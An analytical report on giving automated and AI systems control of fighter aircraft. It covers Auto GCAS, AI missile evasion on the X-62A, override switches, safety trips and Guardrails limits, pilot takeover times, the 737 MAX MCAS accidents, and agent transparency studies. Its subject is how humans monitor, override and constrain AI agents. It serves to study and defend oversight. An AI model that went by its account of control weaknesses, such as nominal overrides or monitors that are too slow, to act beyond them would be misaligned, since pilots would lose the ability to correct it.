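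The first priority can also stop the system from acting at all. Skoog says it manoeuvres only with "reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse", and integrity checks run at each stage. If the position data are bad, the pilot may lose protection but will not get a violent pull-up in the wrong place. Lyons and colleagues say the design goal is to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of accident in the historical record.

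The pilot can override a recovery or switch the system off. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* recounts that the override was a condition of acceptance because pilots insisted on keeping final authority. The override also guards against faulty activation, which is why LeClair and colleagues want a manual disconnect in any civil version. However, nothing in this arrangement prevents a disoriented pilot from overriding a recovery that is needed.

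By PACT's definitions, Auto GCAS works at level 5, where the software acts and the pilot can only interrupt. In practice, it also gives the pilot advance notice. Two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other and meet as the recovery becomes due, so an alert pilot can pull up first. Disoriented pilots can also start a similar recovery themselves, using a function called PARS.

### Lives saved, and crashes outside its reach

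On 2 December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported the latest count from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, who said the ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The article covered a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install the system on Israel's F-16s. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026).

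Other counts are higher because they include the F-22. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that the system has saved 15 people and 11 F-16s, and describes three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one definite. The F-16 total has risen by only one since that article, so either such emergencies have become rarer or the published count is out of date.

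Most of the individual saves are convincing. In two cases from 2020, pilots blacked out over the Nevada test range, and the software took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. The Safety Center told Popular Science that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped finish the recovery. They might have woken in time without the software, but that seems unlikely.

To calculate a success rate, however, we would need to know both the number of saves and the number of times an F-16 with a working system hit the ground anyway, and a public list of such crashes is hard to find. The programme has had this problem before. Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot, reviewed the case for Auto GCAS in 2003 and found that the existing study "did not have denominators". After he added flying hours, the importance of these accidents became clear and the programme revived.

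Auto GCAS protects a working aircraft from its pilot's lapses, but it cannot prevent every crash. Cohen (2024), in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*, reported that an F-16C crashed in a field after partially losing power, which a pull-up does not restore. The system also cannot help aircraft that don't carry it. A test pilot and a photographer died in 2001 when their jet flew into the ground, and a later commander of the pilot's squadron told Air Force Reserve Command that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

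### How pilots came to trust it

The pilots who tested the system were the first users to trust it. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 minutes to an hour each. The pilots cared most that the system did not interrupt them needlessly. They also valued its reliability and the chevrons, and liked that the wings-level 5-g pull was what they would have done themselves.

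Ordinary squadrons took longer. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises a study of operational F-16 pilots that ran from 2015 to 2018, with a survey and interviews in each of three years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |

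In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors had made them uncertain, and some units flew with it off. Then stories spread of pilots it had saved. The tipping point was a video of a student's rescue, which had become "kind of legendary" by the third year. Instructors also had pilots practise with PARS, so more of them knew what an automatic recovery felt like.

These results are encouraging but inconclusive. The number of survey responses fell by almost half, and if sceptics were the first to stop answering, trust would seem to rise even if nobody had changed their mind. The saves, the training and the engineers' improvements also came in the same period, so the study cannot separate their effects. The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation. If so, about two-thirds had still not experienced one in the year when trust was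 universal, and their trust rested largely on training and other people's videos.

Pilots probably came to accept this system because it has one purpose and acts rarely, late and briefly. In the 45-degree dive, the roll and pull take less than six seconds, and they start only after a pilot who had noticed the ground would normally have acted. The software therefore hardly ever contradicts a decision the pilot has made.

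The trigger can also be tested. Skoog's team planned dives at real terrain, first with at least four seconds to spare, then with three, two and 1.5. Airman Magazine reports that the whole programme recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. The true failure rate under similar conditions is therefore probably below 0.2 per cent.

Too much trust is also dangerous. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots will fly more aggressively if they believe the system will always save them, and that they could use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can go. The 1.5-second budget came from pilots who did not hold that belief. If pilots begin to rely on the recovery, they will reach the trigger point more often, and the remaining map and navigation errors will matter more.

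### Have Remy and the simulated missile

Pilots have as little time to avoid a missile as they do to avoid the ground, so automatic evasion seems a natural next step. The Have Remy project tested it in late 2025 on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the aircraft received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and the AI flew an evasive manoeuvre. "The pilot didn't have to do anything," said OJ Sanchez, who runs Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works.

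The team varied the simulated conditions at random, hoping that real flight would fall within the range the agents had trained on. It started with dozens of agents, moved the best to more realistic simulators, and flew at least five on the aircraft in about half a dozen flights. Lockheed Martin says the agents trained on billions of simulated missions. Its engineers could correct an agent and load the new version within hours.

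In the Have Remy tests, according to Aerospace America, the crew took off by hand, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". They took the controls back once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. The crew therefore consented to each run and knew what was coming. The tests examined whether an agent could fly the manoeuvre, but not whether software should decide when to take the aircraft from a pilot who is busy with something else.

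It also did not measure how well the agents survive. Some of the scenarios were impossible to escape, and the participants stressed that they were testing whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real aircraft. They agreed that it did, which is an achievement for the training method. But before an air force let an agent act without asking, it would need to compare the agent's survival rate with that of pilots facing the same missiles.

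One manoeuvre shows how different this is from Auto GCAS. To go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats in negative g. The flight test engineer James Wang called his flight "extremely nauseating". The move may have been good, but a pilot who doesn't recognise a manoeuvre cannot quickly tell a clever evasion from a fault, and so has little basis for deciding whether to override it.

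### From terrain to threats

The two systems differ most in what triggers them. Collision avoidance responds to terrain, which is fixed and mapped, although interference with satellite navigation could give the aircraft a wrong position. Missile evasion responds to a warning from a sensor that an enemy can try to fool. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre notes that data about an opponent are hard to obtain in real combat and not always accurate, whereas the AI that beat a human pilot in DARPA's simulated dogfights received perfect data directly. The missile in Have Remy was also simulated, so the flights provide little evidence about false warnings.

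| | Ground collision | Missile evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Own position and a stored map | A warning that an enemy may be able to provoke |
| Cost of acting needlessly | A few seconds of control | Possibly the attack, height and speed, or a collision |
| Right response | Nearly always the same pull-up | Depends on the missile, the terrain and nearby aircraft |
| Realistic test | Dives at real terrain | Simulated missiles, if a crew is aboard |
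| Proof of success | Usually plain from the recording | Often unclear, since the missile might have missed anyway |

The comparison used to choose between consent and veto also applies to acting with no veto at all, and it helps to show how much the trigger matters. Suppose that evading immediately, rather than waiting for the pilot, raises the chance of surviving a real missile from 60 to 80 per cent, and that a needless evasion ruins an attack worth a fiftieth as much as an aircraft and its pilot. Each evasion of a real missile is then worth a fifth of an aircraft and its pilot, so automatic evasion is the better choice as long as there are fewer than ten false warnings for every real one.

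That limit is lower when the aircraft has wingmen. Fighters usually fly in twos or fours, and the Joint Air Power Competence Centre points out that handing one of them to an AI affects the whole formation. If each sudden turn carries a 1 per cent risk of a collision that destroys two aircraft, the limit falls to between four and five false warnings. These figures are invented. In practice, the enemy can influence the number of false warnings, because once it learns that a certain signal makes fighters break off an attack, it can easily send that signal again. Ordinary test flights cannot show how often that will happen.

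The comparison supports letting software act without consent when asking would use up the time needed to act and an alert pilot would already have responded. The trigger should rely on data that the aircraft can check and an enemy cannot easily manipulate. A needless activation should have only minor consequences. The action should be short, familiar to the pilot, and within the limits of the aircraft and the pilot's body. The pilot should be able to stop it and to switch the function off beforehand. If the data fail their checks, the software should leave the controls alone.

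Auto GCAS meets nearly all of these conditions at once, so designers cannot tell from its record which ones they could safely relax. The test pilots said in interviews that needless activations troubled them more than anything else. This suggests that the quality of the warning is a better place to start than the agent's flying.

Setting permissions task by task helps here too. Releasing flares is brief and familiar, and a needless release matters little while flares remain, so it comes close to meeting the conditions even when the warning is doubtful. A hard evasive turn does not come close, but a pilot could still arm it for one leg of the flight, much as the Have Remy crews pressed "go", provided the agent acts only when two different kinds of sensor agree and the path is clear of terrain and wingmen. Limiting the agent to behaviour that the pilot can recognise in time to stop it would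 rule out some of its stranger manoeuvres and perhaps reduce the aircraft's chances of escape.

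## Taking control back from an AI that is flying the aircraft

An override is a pilot's action that stops or replaces what the assistant is doing. When an AI agent is flying, the pilot may need the override in the middle of a hard turn, with only a second or two to act and attention on something else. Fitting an override switch is easier than ensuring that the pilot realises in time that it is needed and that the aircraft is flyable once the pilot presses it.

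### What an override has to do

In an 8-g turn, an arm that weighs 4 kilograms feels as if it weighs 32, so the pilot may be unable to lift a hand to a panel or a tablet. The override belongs on the stick or throttle, where the pilot's hands normally are. F-16s already have a paddle on the stick that interrupts the autopilot while the pilot presses it. Pilots can easily bump a switch in that position, so its shape and stiffness have to prevent accidental takeovers without slowing deliberate ones.

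The override should work at once, without a confirmation prompt and without waiting for the agent to finish its manoeuvre. But cutting off the agent instantly can leave the aircraft in a dangerous state. For example, the agent may be holding a level turn of about 6 g at 80 degrees of bank while the pilot's hand rests on a centred stick, which in an F-16 commands about 1 g. If control passes straight to the stick, the wings no longer produce enough lift to hold the aircraft up, and it drops about 50 feet in the first two seconds, which is half the altitude of a fighter flying at 100 feet.

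How the AI hands over control matters much less in a slow aircraft. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes an autonomous two-seat light aeroplane whose safety pilot gets stick-and-rudder control back simply by disengaging the autopilot. A fighter's override might have to fade out the AI's command over half a second, or level the wings before handing over. Either method delays the pilot's full control, so a firm movement of the stick should cut the transition short.

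After a takeover, the agent has to stay disconnected until the pilot hands control back to it. Otherwise, it will act again if whatever made it act is still present. Automatic ground collision avoidance needs its own switch, because a pilot who stops a dogfighting agent will usually still want that protection.

The override switch must not depend on the software it stops. If the agent's own program has to read the switch and shut itself down, the switch will not work when that program freezes. A safer switch uses separate hardware to block the agent's commands before they reach the flight controls, and engineers can test that hardware without the agent.

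### Stopping, correcting and forbidding

Stopping the AI leaves the pilot with all the work it was doing. Often a correction is enough, as when Search gave the combat drone a new heading after it made an inappropriate turn. Correcting the AI is less work than taking over, but it only works if the AI follows the new instruction, so the pilot can't rely on it when the AI has malfunctioned.

The pilot or the designer can also forbid one kind of action in advance, such as descending below a set altitude, and leave the agent free to do everything else. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe Guardrails, a system that enforces such limits. They tested it in September 2024 on the X-62A, the modified F-16 later used for the missile-evasion flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft with instructions to try to break the limits, so the tests show how the limits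 work on a real fighter but not how a learned agent behaves when it reaches one.

Guardrails repeatedly simulates an escape manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and works out how much margin *h* would remain before that escape broke a limit. It then mixes two commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × escape command, with *λ* = e^(−*βh*).

When the aircraft is far from any limit, *λ* is close to zero and the pilot's command passes through unchanged. *λ* reaches 1 when the margin is gone, and *β* sets how steeply it rises. For example, if *λ* is 0.8 and the pilot asks for 0 g to push the nose down while the escape calls for 1.5 g, the aircraft gets 1.2 g.

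The aircraft passed all 14 test scenarios over five flights. In one, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them and the pilot always kept some control, but near the floor it bobbed up and down as authority moved back and forth. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose not to. In another test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards a forbidden area. *λ* was close to 1 throughout, so the pilot had almost no control over the roll. The aircraft exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g because its real controls overshot the simplified model.

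The tests also show that a limit written for an AI could restrict a pilot who has just taken over from it. If a missile is approaching, the pilot may have good reason to cross an airspace boundary. An override should therefore stop the agent and lift limits on tactics and airspace, but keep the limits that prevent the aircraft from breaking up or hitting the ground.

### Safety trips and the X-62A dogfights

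The X-62A comes close to meeting the requirements for an override, because its purpose is to fly unproven control systems. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023), a specially trained F-16 instructor sits in the back seat and can shut off the simulation and autonomy systems at any time, which returns the jet to its normal F-16 controls. Only three people were qualified for that seat at the time. Anyone who passes a flight physical can sit in front. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat there in May 2024 while AI flew the jet at more than 550 miles an hour.

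The test system runs alongside the original flight control computer rather than replacing it, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* notes that the system also has a separate control stick. If the AI's software fails, the safety pilot still has a conventional aircraft to fly.

The aircraft can also disconnect the AI automatically. The Air Current reports that a system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they added machine learning. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that after a trip "things still look like they're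 going bad initially" and then slowly improve. A pilot who had never felt this could easily fight the recovery.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) is a safety analysis of a hypothetical flight test in which several people share the work of supervising a neural network. The safety pilot watches for exceeded limits and is ready to take over, a second person switches the network on and off, and a control room decides when to end a test. In a single-seat fighter, one pilot would have to do all of this while fighting.

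DARPA used the X-62A for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. AI first flew the aircraft in December 2022, and in September 2023 AI agents flew it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. DARPA's programme manager said they never had to during the 21 flights leading up to the dogfights either, according to *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

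The absence of takeovers in 21 flights is encouraging, but even if the true rate were as high as 13 per cent of flights, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none. The number of automatic trips would be more informative, because a trip can end a dangerous run before the safety pilot needs to act, but that number is hard to find in public accounts.

Because the switch went unused, we also know little about whether it would have worked in time. Kohler writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, which is likely for a nose-to-nose pass, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could hardly have noticed and corrected a wrong turn in that time, so the pilot would have had to use the switch earlier in the pass.

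### From one test aircraft to standard fighters

*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in further X-62A tests in April 2026, an AI agent completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor under the aircraft. A second project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators, which is a different safeguard from the switch a safety pilot uses to stop the AI.

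A separate programme, VENOM, puts AI into ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had begun flying one. The conversion kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot uses a single switch to move between human and AI control. Leaving the core software unchanged is a good sign for independence from the AI, because the F-16's own controls have been in service for decades. But it doesn't show what happens in the second after the pilot switches back to human control.

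Sweden's Gripen E has a similar separation. About a tenth of its code is critical to flight and the rest handles tactics, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Are Military Avionics Systems Ready for Artificial Intelligence?*. In 2025 the German company Helsing tested its Centaur agent on the aircraft against another Gripen flown by a human pilot. Centaur manoeuvred the jet and cued its pilot to fire. A video shows the pilot raising his hands away from the stick to prove that the AI was flying.

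Saab, which builds the Gripen, has since flown its own agents on the jet in combat scenarios beyond visual range, as Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November 2026. Saab says the agents are suited to either supporting a pilot in the cockpit or flying an uncrewed aircraft.

| Flights | What the AI controlled | What the pilot did | How control returned | Not disclosed |
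|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Manoeuvring | Watched, and never had to intervene | Safety pilot's switch or an automatic trip | Who won; number of automatic trips |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Manoeuvring, guided by a live sensor | Not described | Probably as in the dogfights | Any takeovers or trips |
| VENOM F-16, announced July 2026 | Flying the aircraft | Monitored the agent | One switch | Where the switch is, how quickly it works, any automatic limits |
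| Centaur on Gripen E, 2025 | Manoeuvring, with cues to fire | Watched with raised hands | Not described | How the override works and whether the pilot used it |
| Saab's agents on Gripen E, reported November 2026 | Flying the aircraft | Not described | Not described | Pilot's role, override, any automatic limits |

Fewer details are available for aircraft that more closely resemble those that squadrons fly. Saab and the US Air Force may well have good safeguards that they prefer not to describe, but the X-62A's record can't be applied to their other aircraft, because it depends on a second crew member and a set of safety trips that a standard fighter lacks.

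### The pilot who is watching

A fighter pilot with an AI flying the aircraft would have more attention for other work, such as managing sensors or directing drones. But the pilot must still give some attention to the flying to know when to take over. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a way to divide attention between the flying and the other work. Smith is at Edwards Air Force Base and Schnell is at the University of Iowa. ACE paid for part of the research.

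In one study, participants flew in real aircraft during live combat manoeuvres while an autonomous agent's control of the aircraft was simulated. They did non-flying tasks related to the fight, sometimes with and sometimes without an "attention calibration system" meant to help them divide their attention between those tasks and monitoring the agent. The researchers tracked gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, participants performed their tasks better, trusted the agent more and had a lower workload.

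This result is useful, especially because it comes from real flight. But better performance on the other tasks does not show that pilots would catch an agent's mistakes sooner, and higher trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it. A pilot could get all three benefits by checking the agent less often.

Other researchers supported by ACE tried to measure whether trust was justified. Glenn Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes work by the company SoarTech on pilots who supervise a dogfighting agent while doing other tasks. The method compares three probabilities of success: the agent's, the pilot's own, and the pilot's estimate of the agent's. A pilot over-trusts the agent when

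estimate > pilot's own > agent's,

and under-trusts it when

estimate < pilot's own < agent's.

For example, if the agent would win 80 fights out of 100 and the pilot 70, a pilot who thinks the agent would win only 60 will take over when it would be better not to. A pilot who thinks it would win 75 also underestimates it, but rightly lets it fly. The method therefore identifies the errors that change the pilot's decision about who should fly.

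Sensors can't directly measure the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance of success. Taylor proposed inferring it from heart rate, skin response, eye movements and behaviour, including how often the pilot took over. Seck (2023) reported in *Teaming Up With AI* that DARPA was recording heart rate and sweating from pilots in trainer jets for this purpose. A racing heart may come from distrust or from the fight itself, a problem that also arises when measuring overload. SoarTech found that a live estimate of the agent's actual chance of success was also hard to compute. Without that figure, a measurement of trust cannot show whether the pilot trusts the agent too much.

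Seck also describes a pilot in an earlier ACE experiment who kept switching off the AI assistant before it could help him fly, convinced that it would make mistakes and endanger the mission. By SoarTech's definition, this was under-trust only if the assistant would have flown better than he did, though Seck presents it as a problem of trust. The override worked, and making the assistant harder to switch off would weaken a control that other pilots might need. A better start would be to let the pilot see the assistant succeed in practice flights and to find out which mistakes he expected.

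### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time runs from the moment the pilot needs to intervene until the pilot has effective control. Published measurements for AI-flown fighters are hard to find, but there is much more research on automated cars. In a driving-simulator experiment published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of around 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they had another task.

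Fighter pilots are better trained than the drivers, and a pilot in danger would hurry. But the drivers' task was easier in one respect, because an alert from the car prompted them to take over. A pilot may have to notice the agent's mistake unaided.

How long that discovery takes depends on how often the pilot looks. Suppose the pilot repeatedly works on other tasks for six seconds, then checks the agent's flying for one. If a visible mistake can begin at any moment and the pilot always spots it during a check, the pilot sees it after 2.6 seconds on average. If the pilot then needs 1.5 seconds to understand the problem and half a second to press the switch, and the aircraft needs one second to settle, the average takeover takes 5.6 seconds. At 450 knots, the fighter covers about 4,200 feet in that time.

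If the pilot looks away for only three seconds at a time, the average wait falls to 1.1 seconds and the takeover time to 4.1 seconds, but checking takes a quarter of the pilot's time instead of a seventh. These figures are illustrative, but the same trade-off applies to any assistant that frees the pilot for other work, and an assistant that is safe only when watched constantly leaves no time for that work.

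Flight testers could record takeovers in a standard form using the Pilot Intervention Rating Scale (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025), which scores each intervention by the harm it prevented. Scores of 5 and 6 mean that the pilot prevented major damage, serious injury or death. Scores of 3 and 4 cover minor damage or injury, and 1 and 2 cover inconvenience. The higher score in each pair means that the pilot had to improvise rather than follow an existing procedure.

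*Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a 2026 talk to flight testers by the scale's developer, Joslin, explains that existing safety databases concentrate on pilots' errors and have no standard way to record their saves. Joslin could not get proprietary flight-test reports, so he searched voluntary safety reports from civil aviation. He found 139, of which 35 described a pilot stepping in to correct automation. In one, the flight guidance showed the aircraft on course when it was about to miss the runway. The pilot's correction scored 5 on the scale.

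*Application of a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale to Aviation Safety Reporting System* says most of the interventions averted an emergency, whereas Joslin's talk describes a roughly even split between emergency and normal conditions. Either way, the scoring rules raise the ratings. An intervention goes into the top category if it happens during take-off, departure, approach or landing, or if it involves a possible collision or an unusual attitude. Dogfights consist largely of unusual attitudes, so nearly every intervention in one would score 5 or 6.

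The scale could still help testers find out which tasks an agent gets wrong. But it doesn't measure how long the pilot took to take control, and a safety report about a successful intervention cannot show how many other pilots were too late. Testers would need to record the time from the first visible sign of trouble to effective control, and include failed attempts.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner accidents show what can happen when designers assume a takeover time that pilots cannot meet. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both accidents that sensor gave a false reading soon after take-off. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines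 Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The pilots had two ways to stop MCAS. Thumb switches on the control column interrupted it at once, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. Two cut-out switches on the centre console disconnected the tail's electric motor and kept MCAS from restarting, but the pilots then had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped automatic nose-down trim, but MCAS bypassed that safeguard.

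Boeing's safety assessment assumed that a pilot would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. A US House committee later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised the simulator tests behind Boeing's assumptions. The tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the false sensor reading that caused it, so the test pilots didn't have to deal with the other warnings that such a reading sets off.

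In the accidents, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots were trying to interpret a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times with the thumb switches but never used the cut-out switches. Their manuals did not mention MCAS. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, used the cut-out switches and landed safely.

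By the time of the second accident, Boeing had told airlines about the cut-out procedure, and the Ethiopian crew used it. But the tail was already badly out of position, and the crew could not turn the wheel by hand at such high speed. Flight data indicate that they switched the electric motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The thumb switches were within reach and worked immediately, but did not keep MCAS off. The cut-out switches kept it off, but could leave the pilots unable to fly the aircraft. No single control met all the requirements for an override.

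A fighter pilot would at least know that an AI was flying. But taking back control could be harder in other respects than it was in the 737, because a learned agent may go wrong in ways that no checklist covers. Another lesson of the 737 tests for AI flights is that a test pilot who knows a fault is coming, and has nothing else to deal with, will take over much faster than a pilot in combat.

### When an override is only nominal

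Sceptics argue that a pilot who hardly ever uses an override in training, and who would be too slow with it in combat, has control in name only. A more reliable agent gives the pilot even less practice. If an agent needs stopping once in 1,000 flying hours, a pilot who flies 200 hours a year with it will face one real takeover every five years on average.

To train pilots to take control back, instructors could introduce faults without notice in simulators, and in two-seat aircraft with a safety pilot, and record how long each takeover takes. The faults should come during busy missions, with the false warnings and radio calls that would accompany them. Pilots who know a session is about takeovers will watch the assistant more closely than usual, so some faults should appear in sessions about something else. This practice takes time away from other training, although part of an assistant's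 appeal is that it saves pilots work.

Practice can't make a pilot fast enough for every failure. For the fastest ones, the usual answer is automatic limits that can disconnect the agent, as on the X-62A. Boeing's redesign of MCAS followed the same reasoning. The new version compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a problem, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilot can counter with the column. Boeing and the regulators also changed pilot training, but they no longer relied on pilots reacting quickly as the only safeguard.

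Automatic limits work well for dangers that engineers can express as numbers, such as height, g-force or distance from another aircraft. They can't easily detect that an agent is pursuing the wrong target or leaving a wingman exposed. These errors of judgement often develop over many seconds, which gives the pilot a better chance of stopping them, so it makes sense to leave them to the pilot and use automatic limits for the fastest failures.

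Anyone who gives this reply accepts part of the objection, which is that the pilot is not in control in the last second or two. Defenders of the override can answer that the pilot chose to engage the agent and agreed to its limits. That choice matters, but like the task-by-task contract, it covers the policy and not necessarily each action.

The objection is convincing for a nose-to-nose pass at 2,000 feet. It is much weaker for an approach beyond visual range that lasts several minutes, provided the pilot can recognise a bad decision. An air force could settle many of the cases in between by measuring takeover times for each task and comparing them with the time available. It should look at the slower takeovers as well as the average. If pilots take four seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and a roughly normal spread, about one takeover in four would come too late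 in a task that allows five seconds.

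## What the assistant must show so that the pilot can judge it

A pilot who has several minutes to stop a bad decision still has to recognise that it is bad. How easily the pilot can do so depends on the assistant's intelligibility, meaning how well the pilot can tell, in the time available, what the assistant is doing, why, and with what confidence.

A display can meet one of these needs without meeting the others. When the agent on the X-62A banked right to go left, the crew could feel what the aircraft was doing but had no way to tell why. A pilot who reads "Stay silent, radar still searching" knows the reason for the advice, but can't tell that a shift of three percentage points in the assistant's estimate would reverse it. An assistant can also display its action and reason accurately while relying on a sensor that an enemy has fooled, so the pilot also needs to know when not to trust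 the assistant.

People read roughly four words a second and follow speech at about two and a half words a second. In the earlier case where harm was eight seconds away, the pilot had two seconds to understand the advice, enough to read eight words or hear five. A 60-word explanation would take 15 seconds to read. There is therefore time for full explanations only before the flight and in the debrief, and a message in the air works best when it reminds the pilot of something learned on the ground.

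| | Before the flight | In the seconds of a decision | In the debrief |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is doing | Which tasks it may perform, and what its messages mean | The current action, and what happens if the pilot stays silent | A timeline of its actions |
| Why it prefers an option | How it ranks options, and which factors it leaves out | The one fact that decided the matter | The full comparison, with the options it discarded |
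| When not to trust it | The conditions it was tested in, and its known weak spots | A warning that conditions are outside that range, or that data are missing | Cases where it was confident and wrong |

### Chen's three levels of transparency

Much of the military research on this problem uses the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and others published in 2014 as a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report. As Chen, Barnes and colleagues summarise it, the model has three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current actions and plans, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the outcomes it projects, including how uncertain they are. The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and foreseeing.

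For a change of route, level 1 might be "turning west", level 2 "to avoid a missile site", and level 3 "home four minutes late, probably outside the site's range". Level 3 comes closest to warning the pilot when not to trust the advice. But the assistant estimates this uncertainty itself, so if it has missed a second missile site, its projection leaves out that site too.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an early test. Participants at a computer gave orders to a mix of unmanned vehicles, and an assistant recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. Its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked information that the participants had, such as the commander's intent. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, using a display with level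 1 only, one with levels 1 and 2, and one with all three. As the display showed more, participants accepted more of the right recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones. Neither response time nor workload rose.

That is the best result a designer could hope for, but the assistant in Mercado and colleagues' experiment was wrong 37.5 per cent of the time, and people look harder for errors when errors are common. An air force would not field an assistant that unreliable. A pilot whose assistant was wrong 2 per cent of the time would probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

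Another experiment from 2016, by Julia Wright, Chen and others, is closer to a pilot's problem because it concerned changes of route. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles and watched for threats while an agent suggested detours. The agent was right about two-thirds of the time. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw the reason, and a third saw the reason and how old the information behind it was. The second group accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the first, but adding the age of the information undid much of that gain.

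This is awkward for designers because pilots often need to know how old a report is. One possible explanation is that the age alone leaves the operator to work out whether it matters. The message proposed earlier for the missing wingman option also states the consequence, but nobody appears to have tested such wording.

Chen and colleagues write that performance consistently improved with transparency across their studies, but they are summarising two other simulation projects, not the convoy. Evidence was also limited for a long time. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, found only five studies that had compared different levels of transparency.

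### Recent tests with controllers and pilots

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that explains advice almost without words. Controllers watched two software agents direct simulated traffic and commented aloud on what they saw. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, optimises the plans of many aircraft together. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display circled the other aircraft that had influenced the agent's decision, and with Falcon it also drew the complete plans.

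The circles helped the controllers find mistakes. In one case Hawk had reacted to the risk that a faster aircraft would catch up with a slower one. The controllers saw that the speeds differed by only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes, and concluded that the slower aircraft "was never really relevant traffic". They found Falcon's full plans useful but "a lot to interpret".

A fighter's display could circle the threats behind a recommendation in the same way. The pilot could then see at a glance that the assistant had counted a missile site that was already destroyed, or missed one that a wingman had just reported. But the circles can reveal only errors about things on the map. They would not have helped the airline pilots who overlooked the traffic at Hanover, because the assistant had no traffic data to mark.

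Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and don't report how many errors the controllers missed, so the sessions show that experts can use such a display but not how reliably they can use it. The controllers were also watching the traffic, with time to talk, rather than controlling it. They distrusted an agent if its behaviour fell short of good professional practice, even when that behaviour was clear and safe. An agent's repeated failures to plan early for a pair of aircraft built up "a sort of increasing amount of negativity".

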